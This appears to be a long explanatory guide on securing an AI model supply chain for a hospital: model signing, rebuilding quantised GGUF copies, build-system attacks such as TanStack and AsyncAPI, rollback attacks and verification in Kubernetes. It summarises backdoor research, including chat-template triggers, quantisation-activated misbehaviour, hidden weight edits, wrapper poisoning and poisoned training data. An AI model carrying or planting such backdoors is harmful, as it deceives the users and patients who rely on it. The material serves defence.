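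Once the hospital has tested a model and stored it in its own mirror, a list of digests is enough to detect later changes, as long as an intruder can't edit the list. The hospital doesn't need to check who made the files each time it loads them. Signatures are most useful when the hospital first downloads a model and when it replaces that model with a new version.

### Datasets that keep changing

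*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) includes datasets among the files that one OMS signature can cover. This works well for a dataset that stays the same, since the tool can treat it as any other folder, but the format has no special support for data that changes. When Maruseac and colleagues launched the tool, they described signatures for datasets as a future extension.

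Datasets change more often than models. A hospital might add new clinical notes every day and delete a patient's notes on request. With an ordinary OMS signature, someone has to hash the dataset and sign it again after each change. Training creates another difficulty. Developers often combine datasets from several providers and shuffle the records, so the training program receives them in an order that no provider signed.

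*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) addresses both problems. This research system uses Sigstore to link signatures to identities, but it computes the digests on the graphics processor (GPU) that trains or runs the model. For datasets, it uses a lattice hash, which adds the digests of the individual records together.

Adding the records' digests lets a provider update the dataset's digest without rereading the unchanged records. Suppose three records have the digests 37, 85 and 64, and the total keeps only its last two digits. The sum is 186, so the dataset's digest is 86. If the provider deletes the second record, it subtracts 85 and gets 1. If it then adds a record with the digest 22, the new total is 23. The order of the records doesn't affect the total. Sentry's real digests are 64 bytes long, and it adds them as 32 separate 16-bit numbers.

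During training, Sentry keeps a running total of record digests for each provider. Every record carries a label identifying its source, so the system can sort a shuffled batch and add each digest to the right total. After the last batch, it compares each total with the one the provider signed. A mismatch shows which provider's data has changed, but the total alone can't show which record. This check also comes too late to keep the altered data out of that round of training, so the developer would have to discard the result or return to an earlier saved version of the model.

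Gan and Ghodsi tested the dataset system on 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts. They report that it authenticated data on a GPU up to 180 times as fast as on a conventional processor. The whole process of loading, checking and preparing the data was up to 27 times as fast for images and 10 times for text, partly because the other steps also moved to the GPU. With small batches, authentication took 13% of the total time for images and 5% for text, compared with 41% and 76% on the conventional processor. Increasing the number of providers from 1 to 128 made authentication only 15% slower.

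Sentry's highest reported speedup for models was 500 times, with the lattice hash. The paper's abstract gives 269 times, which was for SHA-3, a hash that ordinary processors compute slowly. With SHA-256, the OMS default, the speedup on the same GPU was only 1.1 to 30 times, because modern processors have built-in instructions for it. Sentry was also compared with a program that hashed each model from beginning to end. The OMS tool can hash pieces in parallel, so Sentry's advantage over it is probably smaller. The largest model tested had 1.6 billion parameters, far fewer than today's large models. Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs.

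These experiments measured speed and did not test how hard the dataset digest is to forge. Because the records' digests are added together, an attacker could search for a set of false records whose digests have the same total as the real ones. Longer digests make this search harder, but an organisation should have a cryptographer confirm that 64 bytes are enough before relying on them.

An Internet-Draft by Sharif instead proposes a signed tree of hashes for training data, like the one in Rekor. Changing one document in a tree of a million requires about 20 new hashes on the path to the top. This is more work than one subtraction and one addition, but far less than rehashing every document. The draft is one person's proposal, not an adopted standard.

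A hospital that retrains a model once a month needs neither system. It can save each month's notes as a fixed folder, sign the folder with the OMS tool and keep the earlier versions. It should use its own key or a private Sigstore instance to keep its update schedule out of the public log.

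## Does the publisher's signature cover the files people run?

A publisher's signature often doesn't cover the file people run, because many people run a copy somebody else made from the signed original. Publishers usually release weights at full precision. Volunteers and companies then make quantised copies and publish them under their own accounts. If Acme signs its "triage" model and a stranger converts it to GGUF, a hospital can use Acme's signature to check the original but not the GGUF file.

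Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 and noted that users rely heavily on community members to produce them. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. One of the three, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of the total. These figures are a rough guide to how many people run quantised copies, because some repackaging only changes the file format and many smaller accounts also quantise models.

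### Why the converter's signature isn't enough

The common GGUF formats divide a model's weights into small blocks. For each block, the conversion program chooses a scale and replaces every weight with a small whole number, so that the scale times the number is close to the original weight. With a scale of 0.05, the weights 0.12, 0.31 and −0.22 become 2, 6 and −4, which stand for 0.10, 0.30 and −0.20. The converted file's digest doesn't match any entry in Acme's signed manifest, so a legitimate conversion fails the signature check just as a malicious one does.

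Fogel and colleagues report that people generally redistribute GGUF files without signatures. If the converter did sign the file, the hospital would know which account had made the copy. But a converter who had added a backdoor could also produce a valid signature, as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. To check that the copy is faithful, someone has to repeat the conversion from Acme's weights and compare the results.

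A converter can also do harm without changing the weights. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to the chat templates inside GGUF files. When a trigger phrase appeared in the user's message, the models' factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. Without the phrase, the models performed normally. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the files.

### Can an outsider rebuild the popular copies?

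Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They examined one file from each, a 4-bit version where there was one, and checked whether an outsider could obtain four things:

- the full-precision weights
- the version of the conversion program
- the importance matrix, if the converter had used one
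- a record of the environment, such as the compiler (the software that had turned the conversion program into machine instructions) and the type of processor

An importance matrix records which weights matter most when the model processes sample text, so the conversion program can keep rounding errors small in those weights. With all four items, an outsider should be able to repeat the conversion and get a bit-for-bit identical file.

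None of the 198 repositories provided everything. The weights and any importance matrix were available for 148 of them, or for 111 if the repository itself had to contain a full-precision GGUF file. The environment was missing from all of them. GGUF has no standard field for it, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the repositories' descriptions. Nineteen descriptions gave the release of llama.cpp, the program that made the file, but none gave the compiler or the type of processor.

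The score of 0 out of 198 thus measures how well converters keep records. The files may still be possible to rebuild, because an outsider can guess the missing details and confirm the guess with an exact match. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) rebuilt nine files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. The library pages did not say how the files were made, but every tensor (a named block of weights) matched.

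Liu and Tsai tried the same with four Qwen models from a converter called bartowski, using two quantised versions of each. This converter also provides the full-precision file, the importance matrix and the llama.cpp release. The table shows how many of the eight files they could rebuild exactly on x86 processors (made by Intel and AMD) and on Arm processors (used in recent Macs).

| What they used | x86 | Arm |
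|---|---|---|
| Only the information on the model's page | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The converter's actual mix of precisions as well | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| That mix and a changed compiler setting | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The mix matters because a label such as Q4_K_M stands for a standard combination of precisions, not 4 bits throughout. For three of the models, the converter departed from the standard mix and stored some tensors at 32 bits and others at five, six or eight. Each model's page gave only the label, but a GGUF file lists the format of each tensor, so Liu and Tsai could copy the real mix from there. They tried all 23 published versions of the smallest model on x86, and all of them matched with the converter's mix but none with the standard one. Using the converter's mix also raised the number of matching tensors in an IBM Granite model from the same converter from 263 to all 363.

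### How a compiler setting changes the weights

The compiler setting affects rounding. Suppose a program multiplies 1.23 by 4.56, subtracts 5.60 and keeps three significant digits. If it rounds after each step, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it combines the two steps and rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088. Some compilers combine such steps automatically when the processor allows it. When llama.cpp searches for the best scale for a block, a tiny rounding difference can make it choose another scale, which changes the stored numbers.

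In the recent llama.cpp releases that Liu and Tsai tested, this happened by default on Arm but not on x86, so the right mix was enough on x86, but most of the Arm rebuilds also needed the setting that keeps the steps separate. The setting had almost no effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, rose by 0.06%, within the margin of error. A proposal to make the setting llama.cpp's default was still open in September 2026.

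Liu and Tsai could not rebuild one of the eight files on either type of machine. They tried six combinations of machine, compiler and setting, and the best matched 170 of 339 tensors. The converter had made the file with an older release, which adapts its code to the processor that compiles it. On Arm, two other files differed in a single tensor, where blocks of zeros had different codes for the same value.

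They also failed to reproduce an importance matrix. Starting from the same sample text, they got values that typically differed from the published ones by about 0.005%, and none of the 186 entries matched exactly. Using their own matrix instead of the published one changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Anyone who converts a model and wants others to be able to check the file therefore has to publish the matrix itself.

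Accepting a near match would be risky. Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could hide about two million small, randomly placed changes in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, among the differences that honest conversions produce. A few well-chosen changes can do more harm. Liu and Tsai slightly altered the numbers for a single word and made the model answer that the opposite of hot is "hot", and their statistical tests did not detect the change. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

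The trial covered only files from one converter, who discloses more than most, and all but two of the files came from Qwen models. It included only conversions with llama.cpp on ordinary processors, not methods that use a graphics processor. The trial showed that an outsider could rebuild at least three of the 198 popular files by guessing, but nobody has measured the total.

An exact rebuild also can't detect a harmful original. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained models that seem harmless at full precision but misbehave once converted to GGUF. In their test on insecure code, the reported difference between the two versions was 88.7 percentage points. An honest person can do the conversion and still produce a harmful copy, which a rebuild will reproduce exactly. The attack may be hard to carry out, since Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a small model and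 did not get the attack to work.

### Releases that are only partly signed

Even someone who runs the original weights may depend on unsigned files. An OMS signature covers every file in the model's folder that the publisher hasn't excluded, but some organisations sign only the weights or a container. An application also needs settings and wrapper code that builds the prompt, calls the model and formats its answer. Developers often copy the settings and code from a demonstration project and adapt them.

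In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), Arif, Lou and Zheng tested what an attacker could do by altering the wrapper and settings but not the weights, training data or prompts. They edited both files so that the wrapper changed the model's answers only when values in the two files matched. Someone who inspected the settings would see only digests, and the marker in the wrapper looked harmless. For safety, the main experiments only added a visible notice to the answers. Other tests added a disclaimer, changed the formatting or tried to reorder recommendations.

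Arif and colleagues tried this attack with fifteen models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose weights outsiders can't access. The added text was visible in 90–100% of cases, depending on the model. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on six of seven standard test sets, so an automatic quality test would probably have missed the attack. They also put a demonstration application on Hugging Face and GitHub, where it triggered no security warnings.

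The paper next considered a release with signed weights or packages but an unsigned wrapper and settings. The added text was still visible in 73–82% of cases. The lower figure is odd, because signing the weights does not affect the wrapper. The paper attributes such variation to how programs display, process and filter the answers, so it is not evidence that partial signing gives partial protection.

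Arif and colleagues conclude that signing the whole release, including the wrapper and settings, and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack. They did not measure this, but the reasoning is sound because an altered wrapper would no longer match its signed digest. The protection depends on who signs, since an attacker who put together the whole release could sign it too. The paper's version of the attack also needs a secret value on the machine that runs the application, and an outsider would have to find a way to put it there.

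Acme can't sign a wrapper that the hospital wrote, so once the hospital has tested its application, it should use its own key to sign the model, template, settings and wrapper together. It can then detect later changes to any of these files, whoever wrote the original.

### What the hospital can do about quantised copies

The hospital should first check whether the publisher offers its own quantised version, as the Qwen team does for some of its models. If Acme signed such a file, the hospital could verify it directly.

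If Acme offers only full-precision weights, the hospital can verify them and convert them itself. It then has to trust Acme, llama.cpp and its own staff, but not an unknown third party's conversion. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the hospital has to download about 14 gigabytes, and someone has to repeat the work for every new version.

The hospital also has to test the result, because a faithful copy may not work. Patodiya tested 305 quantised and full-precision files from Ollama's official library on 164 programming tasks. Seven files solved at most six tasks each, although other versions of the same models worked. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven and found that they were exact conversions of the original weights. One coding model with 3 billion parameters solved none of the tasks at its lowest precision, but solved 106 to 113 when converted with an importance matrix.

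All seven faulty files were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion parameters, so the hospital could avoid most of this risk by choosing 4 bits or more. It also has to keep the right chat template. Two files from another converter lacked one and solved 16 and 18 tasks, compared with 98 and 101 with the correct template. Patodiya's quick test takes about 30 seconds per file on a consumer graphics card, but it covers only programming, so the hospital would need a similar test with patients' messages.

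Approving a few named converters takes much less work, and a short list would cover many popular models. The hospital would then have to trust that each converter is honest and that their account and computer are secure. It should also pin the digest of each file it has tested.

The hospital can also compare the chat template in the GGUF file with Acme's original, line by line, using a tool that Fogel and colleagues released. The comparison would expose an added trigger, or a change like the one in the malicious GGUF files of November 2026, but it would also flag harmless corrections. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* describes another free tool, GGUF Radar, which looks for hidden programs and suspicious instructions without running the model. Neither tool can establish that the weights are faithful to Acme's.

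Finding the same model under several names is also weak evidence. Patodiya found one faulty conversion of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 in Ollama's library and under three other names on Hugging Face. Comparing these copies would not have revealed the fault, because they all contained the same weights.

The hospital could instead accept only copies that come with a complete recipe. Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a list of everything they used:

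- the digest of the full-precision weights
- the precision of each tensor
- the digest of the importance matrix
- the llama.cpp release and compiler settings
- the tokenizer, template and other metadata

Independent volunteers would repeat the conversion and record the results in a public log. The Linux distribution Debian has shown that this can work for ordinary software. Outsiders can exactly rebuild over 96% of the packages in one of its releases. For GGUF, a tool called ggufpacker already records conversion recipes and publishes the results of rebuilding files on different machines.

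A hospital that required a recipe would currently have to refuse nearly every popular GGUF file. If it rebuilt a file itself, it would do all the work of an in-house conversion and have its own copy, so it would have little need for the converter's. Recipes save work only when someone else has already rebuilt the file and the hospital trusts the result.

Rebuilding only random parts of a file doesn't help much either. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If 100 blocks had been altered, the hospital would have to check about 810,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the altered ones. If only one block had been altered, it would have to check 95% of the file for the same chance.

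For the system that sorts patients' messages, the hospital should convert Acme's signed weights itself, at 4 bits or more, then test the result and sign it. Developers who only want to try a model on an isolated machine can use a pinned file from an approved converter.

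## What does a valid signature fail to prove?

When the hospital verifies Acme's weights before converting them, a successful check shows that someone with access to Acme's identity signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't show that Acme chose to sign them, that they are safe to use, or that they are the latest version. In 2026 attackers repeatedly published malware with valid signatures by getting software projects' own build systems to sign it.

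### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. Its developers publish them on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, through a feature called trusted publishing, which lets them specify which GitHub repository and workflow may publish each package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it an OIDC token, which npm accepts in place of a password. Each release comes with a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which build system made an artifact and from which source. Fulcio issues the signing certificate, as it does for other keyless signatures.

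On 11 May 2026 an attacker used this route to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attacker submitted a proposed code change, and an automated test ran it before anyone had reviewed it. The test left altered files in a cache, where GitHub keeps files from one build to speed up the next. About eight hours later, a developer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered files, and the attacker's code in them took the workflow's token and published the malware. The attacker did not steal an npm password or edit the release workflow.

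The attestations on the malicious packages accurately named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, just as those on genuine releases do. The check would have passed even for a user who had specified the full signing identity, the strictest setting in Cosign.

The malware collected passwords and access tokens from machines that installed it, then used them to publish infected versions of the victims' packages. It infected more than 170 packages, according to the maintainers of SLSA, a framework of security levels for build systems. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) lists Mistral AI's JavaScript and Python client libraries among them. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was also a victim, though outside investigators found no evidence of tampering with the code the company delivers to users.

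An outside researcher reported the malware about half an hour after it appeared. TanStack had no alert of its own. It also couldn't remove most of the bad versions, because npm doesn't let a project remove a package that other packages depend on. TanStack had to ask npm's staff to remove them, and people could still install the malware in the meantime.

### What the SLSA levels require

SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

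| Build level | Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A provenance statement, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as a build from the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted build service that signs the statement | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened service that isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets away from them | Tampering during the build |

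Kurmi, of the security company StepSecurity, wrote that the malicious packages had valid SLSA Level 3 attestations, and several other reports made the same claim. SLSA's maintainers replied that the signatures were valid but that npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. The levels are easy to confuse because the attestation that Kurmi reproduces names the build service but not its level, so readers have to look up what that service guarantees.

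A Level 3 service must prevent one build from altering a cache that another build uses. It must also keep signing secrets out of reach of the code it is building. The TanStack attack broke both rules, so Level 3 isolation would have blocked this route. Nobody has repeated the attack on a Level 3 service to confirm this, but TanStack's analysis found that the attack could not have worked without the altered cache.

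Projects on GitHub currently reach Level 3 by running a shared workflow that somebody else maintains. This reduces the number of people who can interfere with a build, but whoever controls the shared workflow still can.

Customers had little chance of detecting the attack from the attestations. SLSA's maintainers acknowledge that a check for the expected builder would have passed, because the builder was the right one. A customer could have required a Level 3 builder, but that rule would also have blocked TanStack's genuine releases.

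The one warning sign outside the attestations was that the packages came from workflow runs that failed. The malware broke the release workflow's tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step, but packages still appeared on npm while the two runs were in progress. SLSA's maintainers argue that an alert for releases from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. Standard verification tools don't check how a run ended, but a customer could check by following the attestation's link to the run.

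This alert is easy to set up and worth having, but it would not catch a more careful attacker. TanStack considers it lucky that the malware broke the tests, because otherwise it could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

### When the source code is malicious

Isolated builds don't help if the attacker can change the source code. On 14 July 2026 an attacker changed the source code of AsyncAPI, an open-source project for describing how programs exchange messages. According to AsyncAPI, the attacker stole the credential of a software bot with administrator rights across the project and used it to add malicious code to the release branches. AsyncAPI's normal workflows then built and published five bad versions. Microsoft (2026) agrees that someone misused the bot's account but notes that public records don't show how the attacker got the credential.

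Here too the attestations were valid, and they correctly identified the repositories, the workflows and even the malicious commits. A Level 3 service would have built the same packages, because Level 3 only guarantees that the service turns the source it is given into a package without interference.

The signatures helped little during the attack. The maintainers identified the malicious proposal at 06:09 UTC, almost an hour before the attacker added any code to a release branch, but they did not revoke the bot's credential until 08:40, ten minutes after the last bad version came out. npm finished removing the packages at 11:18, and until then anyone who checked the signatures would have found nothing wrong. A developer had proposed a fix for the underlying weakness in May, but nobody had merged it.

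Similar attacks followed:

- On 4 August someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a storage library with about 127 million downloads a week. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, an opinion column, reports that the malware spread to more than 1,280 packages within hours.
- Later that month, attackers published ten malicious versions of a code generator, all with valid provenance, as described in Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).
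- On 9 September an attacker with access to a small project's main branch rewrote its release workflow so that it would publish without anyone's approval. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, the attestation is still in Sigstore's public log and names the attacker's commit.

Researchers also found more than 1,500 npm packages that a stranger could have taken over by registering an abandoned repository name, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). Releases published through such a takeover would have had valid attestations too.

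SLSA version 1.2 added a Source Track to address malicious commits. It records how each change entered the code, including who was involved and whether the project's review rules were in force. A customer can then refuse a package unless its source went through review. AsyncAPI's branch rules didn't apply to administrators, so the bot could add code without review. A policy requiring review should have blocked the resulting package. But such a policy depends on reviewers reading the changes. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, written for an earlier version, lists reviewers who approve changes without reading them as a problem the framework doesn't address.

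### What carries over to models

All these attacks involved code packages. Nobody seems to have reported a malicious model that an attacker signed this way, but so few publishers sign models that attackers have had little reason to try.

The method would work on models too. Suppose Acme has a GitHub workflow that collects the finished weights of its triage model, adds the configuration and tokenizer, and signs the folder. An attacker who got code into that workflow could change the chat template just before signing, or use the workflow's token to sign a different folder. Either folder would pass the hospital's check. Signing with a company certificate instead wouldn't prevent this if the workflow could use the certificate's private key.

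Damage from a compromised model would probably spread more slowly than the TanStack malware, which ran as soon as someone installed an infected package. Many projects also install new package versions automatically. With a safetensors model, the attacker would have to add a Python file, switch to pickle or alter the model's answers. A hospital that pins its models would not receive the new version until it chose to.

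A provenance attestation also tends to cover less of a model's history than of a code package's. A code package's build starts from source code that people can read. The most important step in making a model is training, which usually runs on a GPU cluster long before the release workflow starts. An attestation from Acme's release workflow would record how Acme packaged the weights, but not which data and code produced them. The training system would have to issue its own attestation to cover that step. In *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, Pearcy (2025) wrote that the OMS project hoped to add information on provenance and datasets to its format.

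The software that runs the model is exposed to the same attacks as TanStack. If Acme had built its container image on 11 May and included the infected version of Mistral's Python library, it would have signed the malware without knowing. Acme's account and build system could both have been secure when the build started, and Cosign would still have accepted the infected image.

### Old versions with valid signatures

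A valid signature also doesn't show whether a version is current. Suppose version 1 of Acme's triage model has a chat template that cuts off long messages, and version 2 fixes it. An attacker who controls a mirror could answer requests for version 2 with the files and signature of version 1. The signature would still verify, because a keyless signature can be verified after its certificate expires.

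The Update Framework's *Security* calls this a rollback attack and describes two related attacks. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps offering the version the user already has, so the user doesn't find out about an update. In a wrong-software attack, the attacker supplies a genuine file from a trusted publisher, but not the one the user wanted. For example, the hospital might ask for triage and receive a demonstration model that Acme signed for a trade fair.

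Rollback can also bring back malware. npm has deleted the malicious AsyncAPI packages, but their attestations are still valid, so a cached copy would pass the same check today. Microsoft therefore advises users to clear their caches and search for copies by digest.

The `model_signing verify` command that the hospital runs on triage specifies Acme's identity and login provider, but neither a model name nor a version. The hospital needs to check those as well:

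| What the policy specifies | A stranger's model | Acme's demonstration model | Triage version 1 | Triage version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Refused | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Signer and model | Refused | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
| Signer, model and version | Refused | Refused | Refused | Accepted |

The name and version must come from something that Acme signed, because an attacker can rename a folder or edit a web page. Acme could include both in a file inside the signed folder. Alternatively, if it gives each model its own GitHub repository and signs from a version tag, the signing identity contains the model's repository and ends with its version tag. The hospital could then put the whole identity in its policy and change the tag for each approved update. SLSA similarly recommends comparing a package's signed statement with the package the user requested, not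 only with the one that arrived.

The hospital should also record the newest version of each model it has approved and refuse older ones by default. An administrator needs a way to override this rule, because the hospital may have to return to an older version when a new one works badly.

Pinning a digest prevents rollback and wrong-software attacks, since no other file will match it. It doesn't help against a freeze attack, because a hospital that already has version 1 sees nothing unusual when no update arrives. The Update Framework's short-lived timestamp file would expose one, but Cosign uses the framework only for Sigstore's own keys, so Acme would have to set it up for its models. It would be simpler to subscribe to Acme's release announcements through a channel that doesn't depend on the mirror.

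### Backdoors that the signer trained in

Suppose someone slips false examples into Acme's training data, so that the triage model labels any message containing a certain phrase as "not urgent". Acme trains the model, notices nothing in its tests and signs the weights. The hospital's signature check correctly succeeds, because the hospital has exactly the files that Acme released.

Better provenance would not change this. Even if Acme trained the model on a Level 3 system that recorded the digest of every dataset, the record would accurately list the poisoned one. The record could help later if someone discovered that the dataset was bad and Acme needed to find the models trained on it.

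The publisher may also have planted the backdoor on purpose. SLSA says its controls cannot directly protect against a malicious producer, and that users need some other reason for trust. It suggests that an open project with many active users has more people who might notice bad code, and that an established organisation has legal and commercial reasons to behave well. The first reason is much weaker for model weights, because nobody can find a backdoor by reading billions of numbers. The hospital therefore has to rely mainly on Acme's reputation, its contract with Acme and its own tests.

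### What other checks add

Organisations can combine signatures with four other checks, which work against different problems:

| Check | Code added during the build, as at TanStack | Malicious commit, as at AsyncAPI | Old signed version | Backdoor from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning files | May detect it | May detect it | Detects only known flaws | Little effect |
| Reviewing source changes | No effect | Can stop it | No effect | May expose bad data or training code |
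| Independent rebuilding | Can expose it | Reproduces it | No effect | Rarely possible |
| Waiting before use | Gives others time to report it | Gives others time to report it | No effect | Little effect |

**Scanning** examines the contents of the files, which a signature doesn't. StepSecurity's automated scanner flagged the TanStack malware. Kurmi shows that one infected package had 124 files, compared with 101 in an earlier clean version, and was 3.7 times as large. The AsyncAPI malware ran when a program loaded the package, so scanners that only look for commands that run during installation would have missed it.

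The hospital can compare two versions of triage in the same way. A new Python file or an edited chat template would stand out, but changed weights would not, because all of them may change whenever Acme retrains the model.

Pearcy argues that signed files still need scanning, citing the SolarWinds attack, in which malicious software libraries went undetected for months, partly because they had a valid signature. The argument is right in principle, but Pearcy's employer, HiddenLayer, sells a model scanner, and the example doesn't show that a scanner would have recognised the SolarWinds malware. Pearcy also points out that a scan only describes a file as it was when scanned. The hospital can use a signature or digest to confirm that the file it installs is the one it scanned.

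**Source review** would have been the best protection for AsyncAPI, but it would not have helped TanStack, where the code on the main branch was clean. It also works poorly for weights. SLSA gives the example of a reviewer who sees that an image file has changed but not the picture itself. A reviewer of a new weights file likewise sees only that the file has changed, and has no way to display its contents meaningfully. Acme's staff can still review the training code, the list of datasets and the chat template.

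**Rebuilding** means someone else builds the package from the same source on separate machines. An outsider who rebuilt TanStack's packages would not have used the altered cache, so the result would have lacked the malware. But rebuilding AsyncAPI's packages from the malicious commits should have produced the same malware.

Chainguard's *AsyncAPI supply chain compromise* nevertheless reports that the company's own builds of the AsyncAPI packages failed a comparison with the project's source, and that it never supplied them to customers. This is hard to reconcile with the malicious code being in the project's repository, and Chainguard doesn't explain which version of the source it compared them with. Chainguard also lets customers delay installing new releases, which could have protected them without any rebuild.

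Outsiders can sometimes repeat a model's conversion to lower precision, but they can rarely repeat its training. They would need the publisher's training data and a great deal of computing power, and even then rounding differences would usually lead to different weights.

**A waiting period** is the simplest of the four checks. A user who waited a day before installing any new release would have avoided three of the 2026 attacks. An outsider reported the TanStack malware in about half an hour, AsyncAPI's bad versions were on npm for a little over four hours, and the malicious release of 9 September was the newest version for less than 36 minutes. The npm program can enforce this wait through its minimum release age setting, which Microsoft recommends.

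Waiting only helps if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. Security companies scan new npm packages within minutes, so waiting can work even if no other user installs the malware first. Models get less scrutiny, and the two malicious models that ReversingLabs found had been on Hugging Face for months. A backdoor that responds to a secret phrase could go undetected even longer.

For triage, the hospital could wait a week before installing an ordinary update and use that time to scan the files and compare the template with the previous version. If Acme announces an urgent security fix, the hospital can call its usual contact there to confirm the version and digest, then install the fix the same day.

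## Where must the check take place?

A signature protects the hospital only if some program checks it and refuses files that fail. Suppose Acme signs every version of its triage model, and an attacker replaces the copy in the hospital's storage. If no program reads `model.sig`, the attack works as well as it would on an unsigned model.

Users often don't check signed software. The Kubernetes project has signed its container images since version 1.24, and other projects can attach signed statements of how they built theirs. To check such a statement, a user has to know each image's builder, signing identity and source repository. Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) acknowledges that "in practice few people do it".

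Acme can't make its customers check anything. CoSAI thinks the customer should decide which rules to enforce, because customers can then react faster when a supplier is compromised. For example, if an attacker took over Acme's signing account, the hospital could stop accepting signatures from that account the same day.

Google recommends verifying a model whenever someone uploads it to a hub, chooses it for an application or uses it in another training run. OpenSSF lists the same occasions and advises checking the model each time it is used. The hospital must still decide which program does the checking.

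### Five places to check

| Place | What the check covers | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's machine | The models a developer chooses to check | Any model a developer loads without checking |
| Entry to the mirror | Every file of a model, once | Later changes to the stored copy, and downloads from elsewhere |
| Cluster admission | Container images | Files that a container downloads after it starts |
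| The download program | Every file it fetches | Later changes on disk, and files that other programs fetch |
| Loading | The files that the program opens | Models loaded by programs without the check |

NVIDIA and IBM both publish commands that customers run by hand to check a model after downloading it. A manual check is fine for someone trying out a model on an isolated machine. But a developer can skip the command, and the model will load the same way.

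A check at the entry to the mirror is easier to enforce, because one team runs it once for the whole hospital. It doesn't protect against someone who can write to the mirror's storage afterwards. The hospital can detect such tampering by checking the model against its approved digest again when a machine downloads or loads it.

The last chance to check a model is when a program loads it, and a check at that point covers exactly the files that the program is about to use. Sentry, the research system that hashes models on the graphics processor, checks models at this point. Common model libraries don't appear to verify signatures when they load a model, so the hospital would have to add the check to each of its programs.

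### How a cluster checks a container

Kubernetes starts containers in groups called pods. To run Acme's image, an engineer at the hospital submits a description of a pod, which includes the image's name. Before Kubernetes accepts the pod, it sends the description to the admission controller. With Kyverno, the check then goes as follows:

1. Kyverno compares the image's name with the patterns in its rules.
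2. If a rule applies, Kyverno looks up the image's digest and signature in the registry.
3. It checks the signature against the key or signing identity in the rule.
4. If the check succeeds, Kyverno replaces the tag in the pod's description with the digest.
5. Kubernetes accepts the pod, and one of the cluster's machines downloads the image by that digest.

The fourth step ensures that the machine runs the image that Kyverno checked, even if someone moves the tag after the check. If the check fails, the engineer gets an error. Kyverno's documentation page *Sigstore* shows "signature not found" for an unsigned image and "invalid signature" for one that somebody else signed.

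According to Kubernetes (2023), the main benefit of this design is simplicity, since one controller can check signatures for the whole cluster before any machine downloads an image.

Kyverno's sample rule applies to the whole cluster, but only to images whose names match a pattern, so an image from a registry that no rule mentions gets in. Sigstore's own admission controller, policy-controller, also replaces tags with digests. According to Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*, it refuses images that match no rule by default, but it checks only namespaces (named sections of a cluster) that an administrator has labelled. If an engineer creates a new namespace and forgets the label, unsigned images can run there.

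Rules for several signers are easy to get wrong in policy-controller. Suppose the hospital wants both Acme and its own security team to sign the image. If the administrator lists the two signers in one policy, a signature from either is enough. To require both, the administrator can write two policies that match the same image, which must then satisfy each of them, or add a rule requiring both signatures to a single policy.

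### Weights that arrive after the check

The hospital's pod might contain only the program that runs models. In that case, the program, or a helper that starts before it, fetches the triage weights from storage or a hub. The admission controller can read an address such as `hf://acme/triage` if the pod's description contains one, but the download starts after admission has finished, and the weights never pass through the controller.

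A more elaborate controller could look up the current commit on Hugging Face and write it into the pod's description. The pod would then request that commit even if a newer version appeared before the download. The hospital would still depend on the hub to return the right bytes, because the controller would not be involved in the download.

KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on Kubernetes, can deliver a model in four ways. One of its contributors compared them in July 2026 and measured how long three of them took to deliver a 140-gigabyte model and produce a first prediction:

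| KServe's delivery path | How the model arrives | Can admission verify it? | First start | Later start on the same machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelcar | In a container image that runs beside the server | Yes | 4,603 s | 16 s |
| `oci+native://` | In an image that Kubernetes mounts as a folder | Yes | 4,586 s | 12 s |
| `oci+fetch://` | KServe's downloader fetches an image from a registry | No | Not measured | Not measured |
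| `s3://`, `gs://` or `hf://` | KServe's downloader fetches files from storage or a hub | No | 2,319 s | 2,442 s |

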